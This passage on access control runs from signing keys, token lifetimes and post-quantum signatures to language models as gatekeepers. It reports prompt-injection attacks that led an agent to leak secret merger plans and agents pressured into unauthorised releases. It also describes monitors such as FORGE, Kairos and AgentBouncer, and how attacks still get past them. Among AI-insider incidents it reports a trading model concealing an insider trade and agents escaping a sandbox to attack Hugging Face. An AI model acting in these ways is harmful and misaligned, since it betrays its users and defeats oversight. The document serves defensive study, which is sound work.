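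An organisation can also limit what each key can access. Oracle's cloud service requires every customer to have its own pair of keys for signing requests, so a stolen key exposes only that customer.

Tokens can have much shorter lifetimes than keys. The table compares two lifetimes for a company with 10,000 devices that stay logged in around the clock. It assumes that thefts happen at random times and that the devices' token renewals are spread evenly over time.

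| | 24-hour tokens | 10-minute tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Longest use of a stolen token | 24 hours | 10 minutes |
| Average use of a stolen token | 12 hours | 5 minutes |
| Renewals per day | 10,000 | 1.44 million |
| Devices locked out if the login service fails for an hour | About 4 per cent | All |

The shorter lifetime reduces the exposure by a factor of 144 and increases the login service's work by the same factor, to a manageable rate of about 17 renewals a second. The last row is a bigger problem for a plant, where a failed login service could lock every engineer out of the control room during an emergency. The plant would need an override to let them in, and would have to protect it.

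A token that expires after ten minutes can still give a thief enough time. In ten minutes, a program that copied 100 emails a second could take 60,000, the number stolen from the State Department. Many systems also give each device a longer-lived refresh token, which the device exchanges for new short-lived tokens. A thief who copies the refresh token can do the same until the theft is detected.

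Short lifetimes do not stop someone who has the signing key, because she can write herself a new token every ten minutes.

### Bound tokens and fresh checks

Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it, but a bound token works only with a secret key stored in one device. The token identifies the device's public key, and the device signs each request with the secret key, so a thief who copies the token cannot use it on another device.

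Storm-0558 entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 by stealing and reusing an engineer's token. Microsoft had acquired the engineer's company and issued the engineer corporate credentials without noticing that the group already controlled the engineer's computer. Binding the token to that computer would have made the copy useless on other machines, but the intruders might still have been able to send their requests from the computer itself. Someone with the signing key can avoid the restriction by forging a token that names her own device.

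A stateful system can stop a forged token even if its signature is valid. The login service records each token it issues, and recipients look up the token at every request. A forged token has no entry, so the controller refuses it. The same lookup shuts out a dismissed engineer immediately, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires. Google told the board that it had rebuilt its login system to rely on such tokens as far as possible. The change was a response to a 2009 intrusion that investigators have linked to the group behind Storm-0558.

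Looking up each token in a central database makes every door depend on that database, and it does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's logins. An insider who can write to the database can add an entry for her forged token, so the people who run the database should not also have access to the signing key. A plant can limit the burden by looking up tokens only for dangerous commands.

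### Forging a signature without stealing the key

All these ways of protecting a signing key assume that nobody can calculate it from the public key, but in the small example anyone can. The public number 33 is 3 × 11, and subtracting one from each factor and multiplying gives 2 × 10 = 20. The secret key multiplied by the public 3 must leave 1 after division by 20, so it is 7, since 3 × 7 = 21. RSA keys in common use have a public number of more than 600 digits, which no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor in a practical time.

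A sufficiently large quantum computer could find the private keys behind today's common digital signatures. Cryptographers have therefore developed post-quantum algorithms, which rest on different mathematical problems. NIST has adopted several and in 2022 asked for further signature methods. One candidate, HAWK, reached the third round of NIST's selection process after two years of expert review.

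In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on the digital signature scheme HAWK. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's structure that earlier researchers had not exploited. The work took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in computing. The person supervising the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

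The attack cuts HAWK's effective key length roughly in half. For the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38. At a million steps a second, that reduces the time from about 585,000 years to about three days. Larger versions remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove much of HAWK's advantage over its rivals. No product had to change, because HAWK was only a candidate. The result matters more as evidence that an AI model can find in days a weakness that specialists had missed for years.

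### The announcements of December 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a new line of attack on lattice mathematics, which underlies two post-quantum standards that NIST has adopted. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that Anthropic became somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run but found no practical break. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell University, one of the specialists who assessed the work, said running the attack would take unrealistic amounts of computing.

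Two days later the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It considered discoveries by AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. But in a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office found no "immediate and widespread threat". The two positions are compatible, since a weakness that few people can exploit today may still endanger equipment that will be in use for decades. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* points out that the joint statement did not identify the affected systems.

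In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so correcting a program will not remove them. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the findings are unrelated to Anthropic's work on lattices. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

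Outsiders therefore cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are, or whether they would let anyone forge a token. But both companies have moved the conversion of their systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. This is some evidence that the weaknesses are serious, because the companies would probably not take on that expense for a minor flaw.

### Controllers that outlast their algorithms

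An office can change its cryptography with a software update, but a plant's door controller may stay in place for 20 years, so one installed in 2027 could still be checking signatures in 2047. If somebody learns to forge those signatures in 2035, the controller will accept forged tokens and firmware for the remaining 12 years unless the plant can change the algorithm.

In June, White House budget director Vought (2026) had already ordered federal agencies to speed up the move in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The NSA's December advice deals with long-lived equipment in particular. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the agency gives priority to firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, which owners may be unable to update after purchase, and asks for spare memory and processing power for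 future algorithms. Signatures under ML-DSA, one of the new standards, take at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older kind, so a small controller may have no room for them. The NSA wants owners to isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix immediately.

The plant has to switch to a new signature algorithm before anyone breaks the old one. A controller checks the signature on an update with the algorithm it already has, so anyone who can forge that signature can also send updates. After that, the plant can trust only a repair made on site or a new controller.

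Choosing a post-quantum algorithm now does not guarantee lasting security, as HAWK's designers found. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommends hybrid systems that combine several methods. A controller that requires both an old and a new signature is more secure than one that accepts either, but more likely to lock the engineer out, as with Sargent's two locks on a bank vault. The setting that selects between these rules needs as much protection as the signing keys, because an insider who can change it can return the controller to the old algorithm.

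## Language models as gatekeepers, 2023 to 2026

The controllers described so far compare values, such as a badge number with a list or a gas reading with a limit. A language model can also take into account the reason someone gives for wanting access. Suppose the plant uses one to control the pump hall door. The engineer types that she needs five minutes inside to close a valve, and the model uses her message, the gas reading and the maintenance plan to decide whether to open the door.

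The model receives both the plant's rules and its documents as text, and it cannot reliably tell the rules from sentences that merely appear in a document. If a maintenance record contains an order to open the hall, the model may obey it as though it came from the plant manager. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Greshake and colleagues described such attacks on working applications in 2023. An insider who can edit maintenance records could use prompt injection to open a door that her own badge cannot, which would make the model a confused deputy.

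### Three places to put a rule

The plant's operators want nobody to enter the hall during a gas alarm. They can write this rule into the model's instructions, rely on a model whose developer trained it to follow it, or put the rule in a separate program that checks each of the model's actions before it takes effect.

Instructions are text that the operator places ahead of every request. They take minutes to write or change, and they can express rules that nobody could turn into a formula, such as refusing anyone whose story is implausible. The model can also judge a reason that the operator did not foresee, such as one given by a fire officer. But other text that the model reads can override the instructions. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested an agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out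 through tools. They instructed it not to leak secrets, then asked it to summarise a document in which they had hidden a fake order for a compliance audit. In all five trials, the agent emailed top-secret merger plans to the supposed attacker.

Training adjusts the model itself, using many examples, until it tends to refuse on its own. Nobody at the plant has to remember to write the rule, and nobody can remove it by editing the instructions. Training works well for general habits, such as giving the operator's words more weight than a retrieved document, but badly for local rules, because the developer does not know this plant's gas limit and the plant cannot retrain the model whenever the limit changes. Palumbo and colleagues also list several training methods against prompt injection that attackers bypassed by adapting to them. Testing gives the plant only an estimate of how often a trained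 model fails, and Anderson's panel already doubted in 1972 that trial attacks prove much.

A separate program receives only a request in a fixed form, "open hall door", and not the engineer's story. It looks up the gas reading and applies the rule, so its answer does not depend on how she words her message. But it also refuses the fire officer, and it guards only against actions that somebody thought to write a rule about.

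An operator can combine instructions, training and a program that blocks forbidden actions. Instructions and training reduce how often the model attempts such actions, and the program stops the remaining attempts that its rules cover.

### Why small failure rates add up

Suppose a model wrongly grants one dishonest request in 100. If someone tries 100 times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

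1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

If a model wrongly grants 1 per cent of requests and each attempt is independent, an insider has a better than even chance of getting in by the 69th attempt. To keep that chance below 1 per cent over 100 attempts, the model could fail only about once in 10,000 requests.

Real attempts are not independent. Some models always give the same answer to identical text, so repeating a refused request to them gains nothing. But a determined insider will change the wording and learn from each refusal, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. Locking the account after several failures, as many systems do with passwords, is harder here because a reworded request can look like ordinary work.

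A separate program fails differently. If its rule is correct, it refuses 100 attempts out of 100. If the rule has a gap, every request that fits the gap succeeds, but an engineer who finds the gap can correct the rule. A language model has no single line that an engineer could correct to remove the 1 per cent.

### A model that decides phone permissions

People often make access decisions badly, so even an imperfect model might improve on them. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the permissions that phone apps request, such as access to the camera or the user's location. The analysis covered 307 people in Britain and the United States. Each wrote a short statement of their views on privacy and then decided on a series of requests from 14 popular apps, for a total of 14,682 decisions across all participants. Some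 requests came with a situation, such as an app requesting the microphone when the user presses the call button.

Six models then decided on the same requests without seeing the privacy statements. They matched the majority of participants on 75 to 86 per cent of the tasks. Agreement with individuals was lower. GPT-4o matched a given person's decision 66 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent when it also had that person's statement. Participants refused about 56 per cent of the time, so a program that refused everything would have matched that share of their individual decisions.

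Part of the gap comes from people's inconsistency. In the study, participants who reported the settings on their own phones refused 23 per cent of the permissions they had granted on those phones. Individual results also varied widely around the average. The statement raised agreement by up to 55 percentage points for some participants, typically those with strong and simple views, and lowered it by up to 33 for others, some of whom had written one thing and done another.

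The researchers thought six requests should clearly be refused, because the app had no need for the data at that moment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six. Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three, fewer than the four that most participants refused. Some models accepted a plausible excuse, such as that a booking app needs the user's location because it offers location-based services. An insider with a good story could try to exploit this weakness.

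When the model and a participant disagreed, Groschupp and colleagues showed the participant the model's reasons. Participants accepted the model's decision in 49 per cent of these cases, and in 60 per cent of those where they had granted access and the model had refused it. The researchers treat this as evidence in the models' favour and estimate that the personalised model was right 79 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of task. But they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the reasons were correct or merely persuasive.

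The model could also leave hard cases to the user. When set to grant access only if completely confident, GPT-4o decided 64 per cent of the requests and never granted one that the participant had refused, but in 30 per cent of its decisions it refused something the participant had allowed. The researchers found this setting using the same decisions on which they measured it, so it may grant new requests that users would refuse. The approach also depends on the model being more confident when users are more likely to agree with it. GPT-4o tended to be more confident where more participants agreed with it, but GPT-4.1's confidence was unrelated to agreement.

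The study shows that models can handle many routine decisions about as sensibly as a typical user. It assumed that no app would try to manipulate the model, so it does not show that models can guard a door against a determined insider. Phone permissions also depend largely on personal preference, whereas the gas limit at the pump hall is the same for everyone.

### An appeal to an earlier agreement

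In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) studied manipulation directly, using agents that ask other agents for help. A recipient agent first agreed to prepare a short report, for example on an event, and to have its facts checked. Its user had not authorised it to publish anything, and the texts it received included a record of this. Another agent then proposed releasing the report outside the organisation and falsely marked the release as approved.

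Boots ran this encounter in 60 matched pairs, with the same earlier agreement, proposal and permissions in both versions of each pair. In one version, the other agent asked the recipient to consider the proposal on its merits. In the second, it cited the agreement as a reason to go ahead.

The recipient requested the unauthorised release in 26 of 60 cases (43.3 per cent) without the appeal and in 58 of 60 (96.7 per cent) with it. The appeal turned an acceptable response into an unauthorised request in 32 pairs and never did the opposite. The recipient got the facts of the report right throughout, so a check on the quality of its work would have found nothing wrong.

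The experiment shows that a few words can change what an agent tries to do while its permissions stay fixed, but it does not show how common this is. Every agent ran on the same small model (Qwen3-4B), both tasks were fictional, and Boots did not test other wordings of the appeal. The neutral version included a request to judge the proposal on its merits. That sentence may have encouraged caution, so leaving it out of the other version could explain some of the difference. The result also does not show that the model has anything like a human sense of obligation.

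In a related test, the recipient made an unauthorised request in all 60 cases even without a claim of authority. Adding the claim could not raise that rate, so the lack of any difference is easy to misread as evidence that such claims have no effect.

Boots also compared defences. Showing the recipient where each report came from raised the rate of unauthorised requests from 47.5 to 76.25 per cent, though the experiment could not establish why. Telling it to check its evidence and permissions, and giving it the results of some trusted checks, brought the rate down to 15 per cent without harming legitimate work. In every version, a separate program between the agents and the outside world compared each request with the user's actual permission and blocked all the unauthorised ones.

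### AC4A and permissions on resources

A separate check of this kind is a reference monitor for agents. Designers of these monitors assume that the model may attempt anything, but they disagree about where to place the monitor, which determines what it can observe.

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, place it at the resources an agent uses, such as the days in a calendar or the details of a credit card. Many agents get either a whole calendar or nothing. In AC4A, each permission combines a resource with an action, for example:

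year 2026, month June: read

Resources in AC4A form a hierarchy, so permission for a year of the calendar covers every month in it. When an agent makes a request, the application lists the permissions the request needs, and AC4A subtracts those the agent has. If any are left over, AC4A refuses. For example, if an agent has permission only for January and asks to read the calendar from 1 January to 15 February, AC4A refuses the whole request because the agent lacks permission for the February dates.

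In a demonstration of AC4A, an agent with permission to read a user's calendar for June could not read July or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights but needed the user's permission to make a particular booking, and then separate permission to read the credit card. AC4A enforces the same permissions on agents that use a web browser by covering forbidden parts of a page before the agent sees it.

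Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a game and on this travel task. They did not measure how many attacks it stops or how much it slows an agent down, so the demonstrations are evidence only that such permissions can work. Its main weakness is that somebody has to describe correctly which resources each request touches. If the calendar's description lists only January for a request that also reads February, AC4A will let the agent read February. On web pages, any element that nobody has described stays visible, which is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default.

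Permissions also last until someone removes them, so an agent allowed to change one event could later delete another event on the same day. The user can let a language model grant any permission the agent turns out to lack. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that this setting offers no security beyond a record of what happened.

### FORGE and rules about an action's history

Sending an email may be harmless or disastrous depending on what the agent has read. FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues built, therefore keeps a graph of events in which each message, file and action has links to whatever may have influenced it. In the example of the merger plans, the rule is:

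refuse the email = recipient outside the company AND an untrusted source influenced it AND secret data influenced it

The program applies the last two conditions along the whole chain of dependencies. If a document comes from an untrusted source, the program marks anything that depends on it, directly or indirectly, as untrusted too. The agent cannot remove the mark by first writing a summary. After reading both the vendor's document and the secret file, the agent can still email a colleague but not an outsider.

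With FORGE running, none of the five attacks that had got past the written instruction succeeded, and the agent still completed its legitimate task every time. Five trials are weak evidence on their own, because an attack that works 45 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of failing five times in a row. The stronger argument is that the rule forbids the email whatever the model tries to do, as long as FORGE intercepts every such email and records its history correctly.

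Larger tests show FORGE's drawbacks more clearly. AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the text that an agent reads. Among agents that also received regular reminders of the user's request, FORGE cut successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent. But the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent, and the average run took 7.7 seconds instead of 5.9. With a much simpler defence, in which a language model lists in advance the tools each task needs, 3.1 per cent of attacks succeeded and agents completed 73.4 per cent of ordinary tasks. A company that can tolerate a few more successful attacks might reasonably prefer the simpler defence.

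Refusals can also improve an agent's work. In simulated customer service for an airline, FORGE enforced rules on matters such as cancellations and baggage, and returned the reason when it blocked an action. The average success rate rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent, because agents often corrected the mistake and continued. The check usually took less than a millisecond, and average running time and cost rose by only a few per cent.

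FORGE can check only actions that pass through the parts of the agent's software it monitors. If the agent writes a program that opens its own network connection, FORGE may miss the connection. Somebody also has to write the rules beforehand. A language model can translate them from ordinary English, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that the model may omit a condition, so people have to check the translation.

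### Kairos and effects that can wait

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of unseen programs by placing the monitor outside the computer the agent uses. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software. Its changes to the user's files and its messages to the network can leave only through Kairos, whether they come from a familiar tool or a program the agent has just written.

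Kairos can also postpone a decision. Suppose an agent is setting up a programming project by following an online guide, which tells it to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version. The script might be malicious, but many legitimate projects use scripts like this, so refusing would obstruct ordinary work. Kairos saves the script in a temporary copy of the files and lets the agent continue. If the script later tries to send the user's private key to a stranger, Kairos blocks the message and discards the script, which never reached the real files.

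A fixed policy decides most cases based on whether the values that control an action, such as an email's recipient, came from a source the operator trusts. A second language model or a person decides the rest but cannot override the policy's refusals. An attacker who persuades this judge therefore gains only part of the access that control over every decision would give.

Hempel and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4.1 as the agent.

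| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Repeating the user's task after outside text | 44.6% | 87.6% |
| Marking outside text as data | 49.2% | 81.7% |
| A detector that screens outside text | 9.5% | 40.1% |
| Progent, which restricts tools by rules derived from the task | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL, which fixes the plan before reading outside text | 0.2% | 38.0% |
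| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |

The two defences that only change the text the agent reads had almost no effect on the attacks. When Hempel and colleagues removed the judge and had Kairos refuse every doubtful action, attacks succeeded about as often as before, but the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of ordinary tasks. The fixed policy therefore provided most of the security, while the judge let the agent complete more ordinary tasks.

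An attacker who rewrote each injection over six rounds succeeded in 8.8 per cent of cases against Kairos and 52.4 per cent against an undefended agent. That test used a weaker agent and fewer tasks, so persistence does not explain all of the rise from 2.7 per cent. The remaining successes came in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge mistook the attacker's words in that document for the user's wishes.

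Kairos adds about 2 milliseconds to each file operation and slightly over 1 millisecond to each network request. The judge increases the text that the models process by 17.7 per cent in ordinary use and 33.6 per cent under attack. Kairos cannot postpone a request if the agent needs the answer to continue. On open-ended tasks under attack, the agent completed 37.1 per cent of its work, compared with a published 55.5 per cent for an undefended agent. AgentDojo's tools are simulations, so the security results come from an adapter that fed their actions to Kairos, not from attacks on the virtual machine.

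### A model that judges what programs do

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives a language model more of the decision. AgentBouncer screens system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, for instance to delete a file. A fixed list settles common cases, and the model assesses how safe each remaining call is and how necessary it is for the user's task.

AgentBouncer catches actions that the agent's conversation could not reveal. In one test, a tool validated a correction to a program, as it claimed to, but also silently tried to delete a file of passwords. The request to run the tool and the tool's reply both looked harmless. AgentBouncer denied the deletion and let the rest of the tool's work continue.

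AgentBouncer cut the success rate of 340 attacks on programming agents from 99.41 to 10.59 per cent, while the agents solved as many ordinary tasks as before. It added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent to each ordinary task. The best argument for using a model as judge is that no programmer had written a rule for each of these attacks. But 36 attacks still succeeded. If each new attack independently had the same chance of success, an insider who tried seven would probably succeed at least once.

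### Permissions that can only shrink

An agent often passes part of its task to another agent, which needs some of the first agent's permissions. If the first agent hands over its own token, the second can do everything the first can. A safer token lets any holder add restrictions but lets nobody remove them.

One design, known as a macaroon, does this with hashes, much like a tamper-evident log. The plant's login service uses a secret key to calculate a signature for a token that opens every door. Before passing the token on, the holder adds a line, such as "pump hall only", and calculates:

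new signature = hash of (added line + old signature)

The holder passes on the new signature and keeps the old one. When someone uses the token, the login service starts from its secret key and repeats each step. If the second agent deletes the line, it needs the old signature to match, and it cannot recover that signature from the hash. It can still add a line of its own, such as "before noon", and give a third agent even less access.

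Narrowing the token protects the plant only from agents further down the chain, because the first agent still has the wider token. Somebody also has to choose sensible restrictions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes systems in which a model picks the permissions that seem to match the task. The hashes then guarantee that nobody can widen those permissions, but not that the model picked the right ones.

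Agents can also exceed a user's limit together even when each stays within its own. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item gives two other agents permission to buy one each, and the user ends up with two items. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which the first to act reserves the purchase. Checking the record and making the reservation must happen in one step, so that two agents cannot both find the purchase available.

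### What a refusal gives away

A refusal can reveal information. An agent that is denied permission to read a file learns that the file exists, which the reply "no such file" would not have revealed. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, points out that the agent can pass this fact on in an ordinary message. A monitor that tracks only data the agent has read misses the leak, because the agent never read the file.

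A single answer reveals little, but ten requests, each either permitted or refused, can distinguish up to 2^10, or 1,024, possibilities. An insider who records which requests the controller refuses could gradually work out what the plant protects.

The controller can give the same reply whether a file is missing or forbidden. Chinaei's monitor also records each refusal as an event and treats the agent's next action as possibly influenced by it. It blocked all three attacks he tried, which a simpler monitor missed, but three attacks are too few to measure how reliable it is. The method also treats harmless actions as suspect when they happen to follow a refusal.

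Honest agents, however, work better when they know why the controller refused. In a medical research system that Palumbo and colleagues tested, agents looked up American drug records without the required approval 40 times in 15 trials. With FORGE, each agent that tried this received an explanation, asked for approval and tried again, and all 15 trials ended with the right answer. An operator therefore has to choose how much to explain. It is worth telling everyone why a door stays shut during a gas alarm, since that may save a life, but explaining why a personnel file is withheld may reveal some of its contents.

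### Plans, approvals and rules that change

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program because the agent works out its plan as it goes. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to write a report from confidential records, which it could process on the company's own computers or send to an outside service. If it chooses the outside service, it needs permission to disclose the records, and a system that grants exactly what the plan needs will grant that permission. Zhou and Zhang suggest looking first for an adequate plan within the permissions the agent already has, and asking the user only if there is none. But the agent may have to look at some of the records before it can tell which plans would work, and that also needs permission.

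An approval can become outdated before the agent acts on it. For example, a manager might approve an email and then learn that the recipient has left the partner company. If the agent has not yet sent the email, the controller can check the approval again and stop the email. If the agent has sent it but received no confirmation, withdrawing the approval prevents a second attempt but does not show whether the first one arrived, and nobody can recall a delivered message. The controller has to keep a record of the uncertain attempt.

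Rules can also lose their meaning as they pass from one system to another. Suppose a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The company's policy records this correctly, but the token for the mail service grants the agent general permission to send mail. The mail service would accept the token as genuine and deliver any document to anyone, even though each part is working correctly. Zhou and Zhang propose giving every tool a description of all its possible effects, which a program could compare with the policy. Someone would have to update that description whenever the tool changed, as with AC4A's lists of resources.

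Even giving an agent more permission can block actions it could take before. In an example from *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the controller searches these permissions in that order. The agent can delete A and then B. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission and leaves only the one for A, so the agent cannot then delete B. It could instead delete A twice, which the original rules did not allow.

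Agenra checks such changes with mathematical proofs before the operator adopts them. Shivakumar and colleagues tested it on 51 changes they had written, 21 of which left all the agent's legitimate sequences of actions possible. Agenra approved exactly those 21. Its approval means only that existing work can continue, so an operator still has to check what else the change allows. When the researchers raised the limit on how often an agent could send a confidential report's public summary, every legitimate sequence still worked, but the agent could now send the summary twice.

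## AI agents as insiders, and insiders at AI companies, 2025 to 2026

External checks limit what an agent can do in each task. An organisation that uses agents every day also has to decide how far to trust them, as it does with its staff. The companies that build the agents have a further problem, because some of their employees can copy or alter the underlying model.

### Access without a motive

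Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, start from the American government's definition, in which an insider uses authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. The definition requires access and harm but no motive. Suppose the plant with the toxic pump hall lets an agent read maintenance records and change pump settings. The agent has authorised access, and it can do damage by pursuing a goal that nobody gave it or by misreading a record. It therefore fits the definition whether or not software can intend harm.

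Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, approach the subject from personnel security, the work of protecting an organisation from its own staff. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and find that the definition still works with "entity" in place of "person". In one experiment they cite, a share-trading model acted on an inside tip despite having information that management disapproved of insider trading, then hid the reason for the trade from its manager. Martin and Mercer doubt that language models deceive on purpose as people do, but at a real company the trade would have been illegal either way.

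Defining an insider by access includes much ordinary software. A backup program, for example, can read every file and could destroy them all through a fault. An agent differs because it chooses its own steps, as an employee does, so it is reasonable to borrow methods that employers developed for people.

Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff. The evidence for this is thin, because much of it comes from experiments designed to provoke misbehaviour, and they acknowledge that models may behave differently in real use. Their stronger, practical complaint is that most American rules on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes that vet and monitor staff may miss an agent with the same access. Meanwhile, the US military's AI platform has gained more than 1.3 million users. European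 rules are ahead here. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), the EU's code of practice for AI developers already counts sabotage by models among the insider threats that signatories must guard against.

### Personnel measures applied to software

Employers can vet AI models in part as they vet job applicants, whose pasts they can check. For a model, Martin and Mercer find the nearest equivalents in the developer's published description, which resembles a CV, and scores on tests of competence and honesty. They also imagine a public body that keeps records of wrongdoing by AI systems. An employer can test a model far more thoroughly than an applicant, because software doesn't tire. But, as with automatic controls in aircraft, a clean record only puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. A model that behaves well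 in 3,000 tests could still misbehave about once in 1,000 cases, or ten times a day if it handles 10,000 tasks daily. Even that estimate holds only if the tests resemble the work.

Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before letting it work more widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. Most known human insiders also turn against their employer only after joining. A model can also change after it starts work, through an update, new data or gradual edits to its instructions, so an employer has to repeat the vetting with each new version.

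Of the controls used on employees, limited access works best for AI agents. An employer can give an agent permissions for a single task and withdraw them an hour later, which few employees would put up with. An agent can also start each task with no memory of the last, while an employee who changes jobs remembers what she read in the old one. In practice, though, agents often get wide access because organisations use them to process more information than people can. Martin and Mercer describe access controls as "never watertight". They warn that permissions tend to accumulate, and that an agent might persuade a manager that it needs more of them to do its job.

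Isolation is the strictest form of limited access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that investigators identified 1,200 agents that had communicated without permission, that 700 of them took part in the attack, and that OpenAI discovered the breach only a week later. The isolation failed and the monitoring did not reveal it, so isolation cannot be the only safeguard.

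Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A configuration mistake in another company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet.

Agents are easier to supervise than people in one way, since a company can log everything an agent does without invading anyone's private life. But if 1,000 agents each take 200 actions a day and a reviewer needs ten seconds for each action, the company needs about 70 full-time reviewers, so it will probably have another model do most of the reading. Martin and Mercer suggest that models from different suppliers check one another, much as colleagues do. Two copies of the same model would be poor checks on each other because they would probably make the same mistakes.

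Agents may also be bad at supervising their own managers. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models as assistants reporting to a human supervisor. The models tilted their recommendations towards the supervisor's personal interests without being told to, even when their instructions required objectivity. Typically a model adopted the supervisor's bonus target as a goal, calculated how to reach it and dismissed long-term value. An agent that checks the plant's maintenance budget for irregularities should not report to the manager who spends it.

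Deterrence hardly carries over from human insiders to AI agents. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note in *AI Integrity* that an employee caught tampering with an AI system faces criminal prosecution, whereas a misaligned agent faces retraining, modification or decommissioning. Integrity Institute's *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* similarly argues that models exercising a professional's discretion have no licence to lose and no liability. Retraining can change how a model behaves, but it repairs the model rather than deterring it. An employer should not want a model that behaves well only to avoid retraining, because such a model would also have a reason to conceal its mistakes. Deterrence can still work on the people behind an agent. Martin and Mercer suggest persuading hostile outsiders that any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI insider would fail and become public.

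A company can cancel an AI agent's credentials in seconds, and the agent does not leave with a radio and a grievance, as Boden did at Maroochy. Pistillo and colleagues want the government to define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model, so that officials can contain it, revoke its access and hold a formal review. But if the fault lies in the model, every copy has it. Withdrawing the model may stop a thousand agents at once, so a company that depends on them will hesitate. Anything the agent wrote also stays in use until somebody checks it.

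### People who can reach the model

A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has a copy of them and enough computers can run the model without its developer's restrictions, or train it further until it stops refusing. Employees can also misuse a model without copying it, and they often have access to models more capable than any on sale. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had another model in August 2026 that it did not plan to release. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters, to test what a model can do.

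Insiders have already misused such access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. They took no model weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the access had been open for several weeks.

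In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to record conversations through a device hidden in an executive conference room. File permissions do not protect spoken conversations. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that he is not charged with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign power. OpenAI has since dismissed him. PJ Media's *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer Over a Hidden Listening Device* (2026) reports that the company found no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights.

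Developers do not claim they can stop their most capable insiders. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic wrote that its security standard did not cover "sophisticated insiders", because this would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Delaney and colleagues, who quote the passage, give the example of employees working with a foreign intelligence service. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy used the term for employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the model weights, so by that definition the standard did not cover the people best placed to steal the weights.

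### What developers would have to report

Laws in California and New York require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but let the companies decide most of the content. Delaney and colleagues propose a common standard in which the threat from staff depends on whether an insider would have the means, motive and opportunity to do serious harm.

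| | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Means | How much more the internal model helps with, for example, a cyberattack than public models do, and whether it refuses clearly harmful requests from authorised staff |
| Motive | How the company vets people for high-risk jobs, how many it has flagged, and any violations of security rules |
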